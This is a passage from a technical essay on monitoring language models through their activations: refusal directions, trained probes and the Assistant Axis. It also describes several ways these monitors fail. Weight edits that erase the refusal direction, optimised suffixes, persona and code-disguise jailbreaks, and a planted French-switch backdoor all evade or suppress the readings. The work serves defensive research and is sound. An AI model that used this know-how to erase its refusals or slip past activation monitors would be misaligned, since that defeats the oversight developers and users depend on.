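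In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) studied how the norm varies during a response. Dadfar had Llama 3.1 models make 1,000 numbered observations about their own processing and invent words for what they found, then computed the correlation between the norms of consecutive tokens in each response. In 50 responses, words such as "loop" were more common when this correlation was high (r = 0.44). These words were nine times as common in texts about subjects such as roller coasters, but their frequency there had no such relationship with the norm (r = 0.05).

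An r of 0.44 means the statistic accounts for about 19% of the variation in how often the words appear, which is too little for judging a single response. Response length can also distort such statistics. One of Dadfar's measures, the strength of slow oscillations in the norm, grows automatically as responses get longer, so the paper also reports it per token.

Changes in activations over time can also distinguish types of generation without using the norm. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, recorded 128 activation entries while GPT-2-medium produced 256 tokens. They ran 15 trials each of reasoning prompts, forced repetition and highly random sampling, along with two kinds of damage to the model. Their score combined how close the entries' persistence over time came to a preset level with how much their synchronisation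 varied during the response. It was highest for reasoning in the undamaged model. They had first rescaled every entry to the same average and spread, so the overall size of the activations can't explain the difference.

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measured how much hidden states change from one token to the next. In a reasoning model, these changes differed clearly between correct and incorrect responses, mostly near the end. In a model without reasoning training, the difference was small. A monitor could reduce each change to a single number by subtracting one hidden state from the next and taking the norm of the result. This can detect changes that leave the activation norm the same. For example, if a state moves from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), its norm stays at 1, but the change has norm 2.

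### Hallucinations and jailbreaks

The norm has contributed little to detecting hallucinations (statements that a model makes up). *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) describes a detector that combines 18 signals, including the norm at each layer and its slope across layers. Two signals based on attention account for more than 88% of the detector's feature importance in all seven models tested, so the other 16, including those based on the norm, together account for less than 12%.

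*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) comes closer to a safety target. It plots the average size of hidden states at each layer for harmless prompts and for jailbreaks, along with the difference. These averages don't show how many jailbreaks a norm monitor would catch, because two groups can differ on average and still overlap too much for any threshold to separate them. The prompts also need to match in length and punctuation, because a longer prompt with more full stops could change the average norm without any attack.

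## What does projection onto a fixed direction detect?

Projection can detect a change that barely affects the norm. When the refusal component of length 10 disappeared in the earlier example, the norm fell by only 0.5%, but the projection onto the refusal direction would fall from 10 to 0. This works only if the monitor's designer has the right direction, and designers usually find one by comparing a model's average activations on two sets of prompts.

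### From two averages to a series of readings

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They put each instruction in the model's chat template, whose last few tokens mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. For every layer and each of these closing tokens, they subtracted the average hidden state on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. They then tested each difference of means, r, on 32 more instructions of each kind. They chose the r that stopped refusals when they erased it and caused refusals when they added it, with as little other effect on the model as possible. They did not select for how well projection onto r separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

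The monitor then computes a reading, r̂ · h, at every token, where r̂ = r/‖r‖. On the prompts used to compute r, the average harmful reading exceeds the average harmless one by exactly ‖r‖. Suppose this gap is 12. If readings within each group typically vary by 2, a threshold halfway between the averages separates the groups almost perfectly. If they vary by 12, the same threshold puts about 31% of each group on the wrong side. The formula for r does not include this variation.

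Some studies divide the projection by the norm of the hidden state, which gives the cosine of the angle between h and r. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does this at every layer of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Doubling the whole vector doesn't change the cosine, but the cosine is sensitive to massive activations, as the norm is. A refusal component of 10 gives a cosine of 0.1 when the state has length 100, but only 0.004 when massive activations raise the length to 2,622.

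### Control is not detection

To erase the direction, Arditi and colleagues replaced every hidden state h with

h′ = h − r̂ (r̂ · h)

They also made the change permanent by editing the models' weights. Qwen 7B complied with 7.0% of 159 harmful requests before the edit and 79.2% after. Llama-2 7B's compliance rose from 0% to 22.6% with the developer's default system prompt, and the edited model complied with 79.9% without that prompt. Scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points in the largest model of each family. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

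This is strong evidence that the direction affects refusal. It is much weaker evidence that the direction reveals harmful requests. Cutting the wire to a fire alarm's bell silences the bell, and putting a voltage on the wire rings it, but the voltage reveals only the fires that the smoke detector has picked up. (In the edited model, the projection is zero at every token, whatever the user asks.)

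An attack can lower a harmful request's projection onto the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues appended a string of characters, optimised to prevent refusal, to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B. At the last token of the prompt, the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless instructions. A random string of the same length left it high. With the optimised string, the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction attended less to the instruction and more to the string. The experiment tested only one optimised string on one small model.

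A readout must be downstream of its target, but here the harmfulness of the request no longer influences the readout at the last token. The monitor can still use the readings over the instruction itself, where the projection is high, because text added after the instruction can't change them. This defence fails if the attacker rewrites the instruction.

### Two things in one average

Harmful instructions that a model refuses differ from harmless ones that it answers in both harmfulness and whether the model is about to refuse. The difference between their mean activations can therefore mix the two. For example, if harmfulness adds 10 along one direction and refusal adds 10 along a perpendicular direction, the difference of means points halfway between them.

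| Prompt | Harm component | Refusal component | Projection on the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 10 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Harmless, answered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, answered | 10 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Harmless, refused | 0 | 10 | 7.1 |

The last two rows describe opposite failures that produce the same reading. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

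In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used token positions to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. They had noticed that removing the template tokens after the instruction may stop a model from refusing a prompt, which suggests that refusal forms at those tokens. They then examined the two kinds of failure in the table, using requests with no jailbreak.

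At the last token of the instruction, the hidden states of harmful requests that the model answered were close to those of harmful requests that it refused. At the last token of the template, they were closer to those of harmless requests that it answered. The hidden states of harmless requests that the model refused were close to those of answered harmless requests at the first position and closer to those of refused harmful requests at the second. The hidden state therefore mostly reflects harmfulness at the first position and whether the model will refuse at the second.

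A difference of means at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction. To test whether it differs from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a prompt could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless prompt, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The two directions therefore have different effects, but the test can't establish that adding the refusal direction left the model's judgement of the prompt unchanged. "No" is also a typical refusal word, and in an example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, adding the refusal direction produced "No" for a harmful prompt too.

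### When harm registers but refusal does not

The cosine between the two directions is only about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to Zhao and colleagues. From this we can estimate what a refusal projection misses. Let û be the harmfulness direction, with length 1, and let c = û · r̂ be the cosine. If a request adds an amount a along û and nothing else, the refusal projection changes by

r̂ · (aû) = ac

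With c = 0.1 and a = 10, the reading rises by 1. If refused requests normally read 12 higher than harmless ones, a threshold halfway between them is 6 above the harmless reading. A harmful request that fails to trigger refusal would then fall below the threshold, with almost the same reading as a harmless request.

If activations varied equally and independently in every direction, the two readings would have a correlation of c, and the refusal reading would account for c², or 1%, of the variation in the harmfulness reading. Real activations don't vary this way, and the two directions come from different tokens. The readings may be closely correlated in ordinary use because models usually refuse harmful requests, but that correlation disappears in the cases a safety monitor is meant to catch.

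The obvious remedy is to read harmfulness directly. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that checks whether a prompt's hidden state is closer to the harmful group or the harmless one. With squared distances to the two averages μ and ν, such a comparison is itself a projection:

‖h − ν‖² − ‖h − μ‖² = 2(μ − ν) · h + constant

Zhao and colleagues report that, on Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The harmfulness signal also changed little after fine-tuning the model to accept harmful requests.

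*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) also found that successful jailbreaks lowered the cosine similarity between activations at the end of the instruction and a harmfulness direction in most of the models tested. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. Jailbreaks that used distracting text or poems lowered the similarity most but weren't the most successful, so a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean a greater risk.

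Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both projections for three kinds of successful jailbreak, at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attack | Harmfulness at the prompt | Refusal at the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | High | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | High |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

A monitor that flags high harmfulness with low refusal would catch the persona attack. It would miss the reworded requests, where the refusal reading was high but the model complied anyway. For the code attack, both readings were close to those of benign prompts, so a monitor that checked only the prompt would miss it.

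Harmfulness became detectable again once the model was writing its answer. Chua and colleagues built a second pair of directions from averages over the first 32 response tokens. On these directions, the persona and rewording attacks looked like ordinary harmful prompts, while the code attack gave weaker readings that were still distinct from benign ones. However, they took each reading at the token where that category peaked, and the position of the peak isn't known in advance during live monitoring. A live monitor could keep the highest reading so far, but it would also pick up chance peaks from harmless responses.

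What a projection detects also depends on the layer. In the same model, the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide around layer 12 and separate in layers 20 to 28. At layer 27, each direction from the prompt still aligns with its counterpart from the response, which gives some support for tracking a prompt-based direction through a response. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* classifies prompts by how the projection changes across all layers.

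Training can also strengthen the link between harm and refusal. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that harmful requests activate the harm and refusal directions together. The average success rate of attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The directions moved during training, so the researchers had to recompute them repeatedly. A monitor's fixed direction likewise needs checking after every model update.

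### More than one refusal direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it caused refusals and erasing it prevented them, with little effect on harmless requests. They then searched for whole sets of such directions, of the form

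r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0

where b₁ to b_N are at right angles to one another. Such a set is a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although more of the directions in a cone worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones.

Suppose a model has a refusal component of length 10 along b₁ only. A monitor that projects onto b₁ records 10, and one that projects onto b₂ records 0. The direction equally close to all five has a cosine of 1/√5 with each, so a monitor that projects onto it records about 4.5. This monitor detects a component along any of the five, but at less than half its length. Any other fixed direction in the cone is more sensitive to some forms of refusal than to others.

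It doesn't follow that models use all these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by optimising text strings to suppress one direction that was independent of the usual difference of means. The strings suppressed it, and the model complied with 36% of harmful requests. The optimisation also rewarded compliance directly, so this result doesn't show that a jailbreak can leave the usual refusal projection unchanged.

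Erasing one direction can change the reading on another, even if the two are orthogonal. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one refusal direction, the reading on an orthogonal one fell in later layers. This can help a monitor, because a change that its projection misses at one layer may show up in the projection at a later layer. To rule out such effects, Wollschläger and colleagues call two directions independent only if erasing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this standard and still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of them together produced more successful attacks than erasing the difference-of-means direction. All the searches used the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding other mechanisms.

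Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate difference-of-means direction for each of 11 sets of requests. Some sets concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes, and others contain requests that a model should decline because they are incomplete or beyond its abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Each mean used only 32 prompts, and sampling noise lowers such cosines. But the safety directions grouped together, which noise wouldn't produce.

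Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. As Joad and colleagues increased the strength, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones at similar rates, though the style of refusal differed. The directions can have similar effects despite their low cosines because an experimenter can make up for a poor match by pushing harder. At a cosine of 0.5, a push of length 20 along one direction adds 10 along the other. A monitor can't make up for a poor direction this way, because doubling a reading also doubles everything irrelevant in it.

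Erasing the safety direction was more selective. Refusals of most safety-related requests fell sharply, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unsupported and similar requests. The projection onto a refusal direction built from dangerous requests could therefore be low while the model is declining for another reason. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that refusal directions are fairly consistent across categories of risk, while harmfulness directions vary more. The two findings are compatible if most of the variety in refusal is among refusals unrelated to safety.

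### The refusal cliff

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives a monitor many more readings. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tracks a refusal score through the chain of thought. It covers models trained by reinforcement learning, including QwQ, Skywork-OR1, Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning, and models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, including the 7B, 8B and 14B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill.

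Their score comes from a linear probe, so it is a projection plus a constant, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. They trained the probe on 256 examples, split between refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. The probe used the last layer's activations at the final token and predicted refusal with over 95% accuracy on held-out examples. They then applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and rescaled token positions in each text to run from 0 to 100 to average across texts of different lengths.

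In the poorly aligned models, the score rose gradually on harmful requests and levelled off near that of well-aligned models from the same family. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens of the reasoning, where a fixed template closes the chain of thought, and the models went on to comply. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

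Feeding each attention head's output into the probe separately traced the drop to particular heads, including some in the deeper layers that lowered the score strongly. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek models originally gave harmful answers to 31.2% and 32.0% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the rate below 10%. This is good evidence that the heads affect behaviour and that the drop is more than an artefact of the probe.

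The high plateau is harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues take it as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the two training groups differ in harmfulness as well as refusal, so the probe may mix harmfulness with refusal, as a difference of means can. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness dominates at the end of an instruction and refusal at the template tokens. If reasoning models work the same way, the score could mostly reflect harmfulness during the reasoning and refusal at the closing template, and the model might never have been close to refusing. Yin and colleagues also trained the probe only on final tokens, so its readings in the middle of the reasoning are extrapolations.

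The squeezing function can also make a steady decline look sudden. If the weighted sum falls through 6, 3, 0 and −3, the score barely changes at first and then drops sharply, from 0.998 to 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05. When following such a probe over time, it therefore helps to plot the weighted sum as well. Averaging over the whole text, by contrast, would hide a drop this brief.

The drop is useful for choosing training data. Yin and colleagues took a set of 40,000 examples and picked the 700 with the largest drop from plateau to final score. After training on these 700, the two DeepSeek models gave harmful answers to 3.0% and 5.0% of the JailbreakBench requests, compared with 1.0% and 2.5% after training on the full set.

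### The Assistant Axis

The same arithmetic works with one reading per reply. Lu and colleagues built their Assistant Axis for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 characters, from "consultant" to "ghost", they combined five descriptions of the role with 240 questions and collected 1,200 responses. They used another model to filter out the responses that were out of character, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each character. The axis is the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean of these character vectors.

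A second method, which didn't use the default assistant, gave a similar direction. Lu and colleagues looked for the direction along which the character vectors differ most. Roles such as "evaluator" and "reviewer" were at one end, and fantastical ones such as "bard" and "leviathan" were at the other. At the middle layer, the cosine between this direction and the axis was above 0.71 in all three models. The axis therefore reflects a pattern in how the models represent characters and isn't just an artefact of subtracting two averages.

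All three models drifted in conversations about emotional troubles and the nature of AI, whichever of three other models played the user. Even in creative writing, a request for a particular authorial voice could move them away from the default. The published curves are averages over up to 100 conversations, so they don't show whether every conversation drifted a little or, say, a third of them drifted a lot. That difference matters for a monitor, which has to follow individual conversations.

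Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test how the axis relates to harm. The first turn, which had 2,750 versions, gave the model a character and an innocent question, and the second asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the default assistant along the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The reading therefore accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, so a reading near that end is more informative than one far from it. The characters came from instructions, and the correlation might be different when a model drifts without being instructed to.

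The axis also affects behaviour. Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ for the projection and corrected the hidden state whenever it fell below that:

h′ = h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, with length 1. If v · h is 3 and τ is 5, the formula adds 2 along v. If v · h is already above 5, nothing changes. Applied at several layers, this cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of ability.

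The best value of τ was close to the default assistant's average reading. Roughly half of ordinary replies fall below that average, so this value would be useless as an alarm threshold, although a small correction to those replies does little damage.

### What one axis leaves out

Projection onto the axis measures how far the model has moved from its default character, but not which character it has moved towards. For example, "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, to capture 70% of the variation among characters. Those dimensions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat replies.

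Directions for single character traits, called persona vectors, could fill part of this gap. Lu and colleagues adapted their method from the 2025 work of Chen and colleagues on these vectors. According to Lu and colleagues, that work showed that persona vectors can control a model's character and that training can move a model along them, often unexpectedly. A monitor with one direction for general drift and another for a trait such as malice might distinguish an angelic character from a demonic one, but it would have two readouts instead of one.

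Long conversations may also end in different places for different models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies started in a region common to all the models and moved towards a region specific to that model, and repeated runs ended in similar places. When different models debated, some shifted their partners towards their own style. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

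The diverging paths and the repeated runs are better evidence for this than the score Ko and Geiping use, which divides the squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies. They treat values above 1 as separation, and every model scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the average squared distance between two groups includes the spread of both, so the score can't fall below 1, and two identical groups would score 2.

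"Attractor" is an analogy here, since 20 turns can't show that a conversation would stay in a region indefinitely. Ko and Geiping also measured the text of the replies, not activations, so it is unknown whether the Assistant Axis would register these movements. If a change in style moved the activations only at right angles to the axis, the projection would not change.

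## What does a trained probe's output detect?

A trained probe's score, like a projection, stays the same when activations move at right angles to the probe's weights. The weights are trained to separate labelled examples, so the examples and their labels determine which changes in activations affect the score.

### How training sets the weights

Training starts from hidden states h with labels y, which are 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. It adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that the scores s = σ(w · h + b) match the labels. The usual penalty for one example is

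−[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

so a harmful example costs 0.11 if it scores 0.9 and 2.30 if it scores 0.1. Designers often add a further penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², which keeps the weights small. The weights with the lowest total penalty then satisfy

w = (1/λ) Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ) hᵢ

The probe's weights are therefore a weighted sum of the training examples, in which examples that already score close to their labels contribute little. A difference of means is also a weighted sum of examples, but all harmful examples contribute equally, and so do all harmless ones.

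If every training example has the same component along some direction, the probe gives that direction no weight, because the best value of b makes the coefficients yᵢ − sᵢ sum to zero and the components cancel. They also cancel in a difference of means. A new kind of prompt could therefore move the hidden state any distance along that direction without changing either reading.

Unlike a difference of means, a probe can use features that have the same average in both groups. Suppose one feature is 2 + L for harmful prompts and L for harmless ones, and a second feature is L for both. L is something irrelevant, such as formality, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 in both groups. The difference of means is (2, 0), so the projection uses only the first feature and has an AUROC of about 0.68 if L is normally distributed. A probe can learn the weights 1 and −1, which cancel L and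 separate the groups perfectly.

This gain depends on new prompts following the same pattern. If a role-play framing raises only the second feature, by 5, the projection doesn't change, but the probe's weighted sum for a harmful request falls from 2 to −3, below the harmless value of 0.

### The same requests inside a longer framing

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes on harmful requests placed inside a framing that the probes' training examples lacked. Those examples were plain harmful and harmless prompts. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a system that checks a prompt before the model replies. They reduce the hidden state at the prompt's last token to 64 numbers and compute a score from those.

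For the test, Doda made 900 jailbreaks by putting harmful requests into templates that add role play, disguises or extra instructions. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions that sound dangerous. The threshold was 0.5.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests caught inside jailbreaks | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
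| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold isn't a good remedy for the misses because the probes already raise so many false alarms. They caught at least 96% of plain requests from two other collections, so unfamiliar requests don't explain the misses. A miss is serious in SafeSwitch because the second stage, which handles refusals, runs only if the probe raises an alarm.

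Widening the first layer didn't reliably improve jailbreak detection. When Doda increased the layer's output from 64 numbers to 1,024, detection rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama, barely changed on Mistral, and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

### How much of a direction the first layer registers

The first layer multiplies the hidden state by a table W with 64 rows of weights. If a change is at right angles to all 64 rows, it can't affect the score. For any direction d, let Πd be the part of d that lies in the space spanned by the rows. Doda defines the probe-visible energy as

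E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

E(d) is 0 if the first layer misses the direction entirely and 1 if it registers all of it.

A random direction gives a baseline for interpreting values in between. All three models have 4,096-dimensional hidden states. The squared entries of a random direction of length 1 add up to 1, so each averages 1/4,096. The expected share of its squared length inside any 64-dimensional subspace is therefore 64/4,096, or about 1.6%.

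| Direction | Llama | Mistral | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful minus plain harmless prompts | 9.0% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| Missed jailbreaks minus plain harmless prompts | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Caught minus missed jailbreaks | 4.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Random direction (expected) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Doda emphasises that 96% to 98% of the direction for missed jailbreaks lies outside the probe's subspace, but so would about 98% of a random direction, and so does roughly 90% of the contrast the probe was trained on. Comparing the training contrast with the direction for missed jailbreaks is more useful. The first layer captures six to eight times as much of the training contrast as expected by chance, but only about twice as much of the direction for missed jailbreaks.

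Within the 64 dimensions, the difference between caught and missed jailbreaks points largely along the training contrast, with cosines of 0.68 to 0.78. This suggests that the probe catches jailbreaks that still resemble plain harmful requests at the last token. But some of this agreement results from how the jailbreaks were sorted, because the probe's score determined which ones counted as caught.

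### Earlier tokens in the same prompt

The three probes missed 696 jailbreaks in total. In 279 of these, Doda found the original request word for word inside the template and ran the same probe on the request's tokens. All 279 crossed the threshold there. The highest score within the request averaged 0.998 for Llama and Mistral and 0.946 for OLMo3, while the score at the last token averaged between 0.12 and 0.17. Plain harmful requests averaged at least 0.88 at the last token.

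A high score partway through a prompt doesn't establish that the probe has detected harm. When Doda took the highest score anywhere in the prompt, the probes flagged every jailbreak, but they also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. On Llama, the highest score averaged 0.998 for both these prompts and the harmful requests. Readings away from the last token are also extrapolations, as they are for Yin and colleagues' refusal score.

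Doda then modelled how the hidden states change over the user's text. The model keeps the 64 directions along which the training states vary most. In that space, Doda fitted one hidden Markov model to harmful prompts and another to harmless ones. Each assumes that every token comes from one of two modes, which have their own averages and spreads, and that the text switches between modes with fixed probabilities. For a prompt of T tokens, the score is

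(1/T) × [log p(states | harmful) − log p(states | harmless)]

Doda set the threshold using only the plain training prompts.

| | Llama | Mistral | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks caught | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Probe's misses recovered | 236 of 250 | 106 of 118 | 310 of 328 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The trajectory model recovered 94% of all misses and raised fewer false alarms than the probes. Its 64 directions contain 11.5% to 33.7% of the direction for missed jailbreaks, compared with 2.4% to 3.5% for the probes' 64 directions. Directions chosen for variation in the states therefore retained more of the missed-jailbreak direction than directions chosen to separate the labels.

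The final score is one number, but computing it takes 64 numbers per token. The experiment doesn't show that a history of the probe's own scores would have worked.

Prompt length is another possible explanation. Jailbreak templates are much longer than XSTest questions, and Doda did not test harmless requests inside the same templates. A model that responded only to long, elaborate framings could get similar results. Within each set of prompts, the correlation between length and score ranged from −0.03 to 0.48, which doesn't rule out an effect between sets. Doda presents the trajectory model as a diagnostic tool and leaves length-controlled tests to future work.

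### A French switch that language probes read as English

A probe can also miss a signal at the token where the model is using it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers deliberately trained it to switch from English to French after a harmless trigger of three particular Latin words. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time.

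The researchers trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers to distinguish French from English, on 30 pairs of sentences. On ordinary French text, the probes gave a high probability of French at every layer. On English text followed by the trigger, that probability was close to zero through most of the middle and later layers and rose to about 1 only at the last layer.

To test whether the middle layers carried the signal, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the prompt's last token with the state from a run in which common English words had taken the place of the trigger. This removed about 95% of the trigger's effect on the scores of French words relative to English ones, whether they did it at an early, middle or late layer. Replacing a whole hidden state can damage the model's output in other ways, so the reverse test is more convincing. Putting the state from a triggered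 run into a run with a corrupted trigger restored most of the preference for French from about layer 7 onwards.

The information was therefore present, but the readout did not detect it. The probes had learned to tell whether text was French, and the text so far was mostly English. A monitor would instead need to detect whether the model was about to switch to French. A probe trained on prompts with and without the trigger might detect the signal, but its designer would already have to know the trigger.

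Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural direction for French. Their measurements give this little support, because that direction was consistent across sentence pairs only in the first six layers, so the middle layers had no stable French direction to compare the signal with. The probes' failure and the effect of replacing the states don't depend on that description, but both results come from one model and one trigger.

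### What happens on a new dataset

Kulumba and colleagues' probes worked on ordinary French because it resembled their training examples. Probes for harmful requests can fail even on ordinary harmful requests that come from a different collection than their training examples. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the collections used in training, but they caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections.

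The training data help explain this. Some of the probes learned to separate ForbiddenQuestions, a set of harmful questions, from Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions. A probe could separate many of these examples by grammar alone. One of the test sets, AdvBench, consists of harmful instructions, which a probe relying on grammar would classify as harmless.

Wang and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by replacing the harmful content of requests with harmless content, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests as harmless. When the researchers also paraphrased a sample of the rewritten requests to change their form, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. High accuracy on familiar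 data is therefore poor evidence that a probe detects harmfulness.

Training on more varied data helps, but probes still do worse on datasets left out of training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text and tested probes on each dataset after leaving it out of training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the training data included every dataset and 0.912 when it excluded the one being tested. On the 2-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5, the AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.829.

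A classifier also identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy, using activations from the same layer of Llama. If a dataset contains only attacks, any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the label, so a trained probe can give weight to that feature even if it is unrelated to harm.

Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the datasets. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, but the effect varied by dataset, from a gain of 21.4 points to a loss of 34.4. These directions accounted for 9.2% of the squared length of the probe's weight vector, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance, so some of them probably carry information about both source and safety. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tested closed the gap.

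Despite this handicap, the probes were competitive with other monitors. The table compares a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with the safety classifier LlamaGuard and with the same Llama model asked to judge the text. The probe was tested on datasets left out of its training.

| | LlamaGuard | Llama as judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
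| Instructions hidden in documents caught | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Attacks on tool-using agents caught | Not applicable | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Harmless text flagged | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

The judge's results depend heavily on its prompt. With a better prompt, it caught 46.0% of hidden instructions, while the probe caught 68.2% at the same false-positive rate. InjecAgent, a collection of such attacks on agents, contains no harmless runs, so a high detection rate there doesn't show whether the probe would also flag ordinary tool use. At the default threshold, the probe caught 98.9% of these attacks with Llama's activations and none with those of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen.

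The monitor's designer can also change the hidden state before the probe reads it. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input. They took the probe's reading at the end of that instruction, then restored the model's memory so that the instruction didn't affect its reply. On datasets left out of training, adding the instruction raised average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen.

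Asking the model to sort inputs into two unexplained classes, "A" and "B", gave similar gains, so most of the improvement came from the request to classify and not from mentioning malicious content. On Llama, adding an irrelevant sentence had almost no effect. The gains were largest where the original probe was weak. On HarmBench, for example, the AUROC on Llama rose from about 0.81 to 0.91.

### Probes in deployed systems

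*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed the probes Google has deployed in commercial models. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts, where a short request has almost no weight in the average. Combining the token scores differently reduced the misses in long prompts to 3.0%, without training on long prompts.

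The same improved probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 20.7% of them. A combined system that sent Flash only the roughly 8% of cases where the probe's output was uncertain had a lower estimated error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty in these estimates was large. Adaptive attacks remain an unsolved problem, and someone with enough control over a model's activations can make a probe classify them as benign.

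OpenAI also appears to use activation classifiers as one layer of a larger system. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes the models as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology and describes tailored safeguards. According to the security company NeuralTrust, these include classifiers that monitor activations while two of the models, Sol and Terra, generate text. If the classifiers predict harmful content, the system pauses the output while a separate check determines whether to continue.

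### The case for probes on agents

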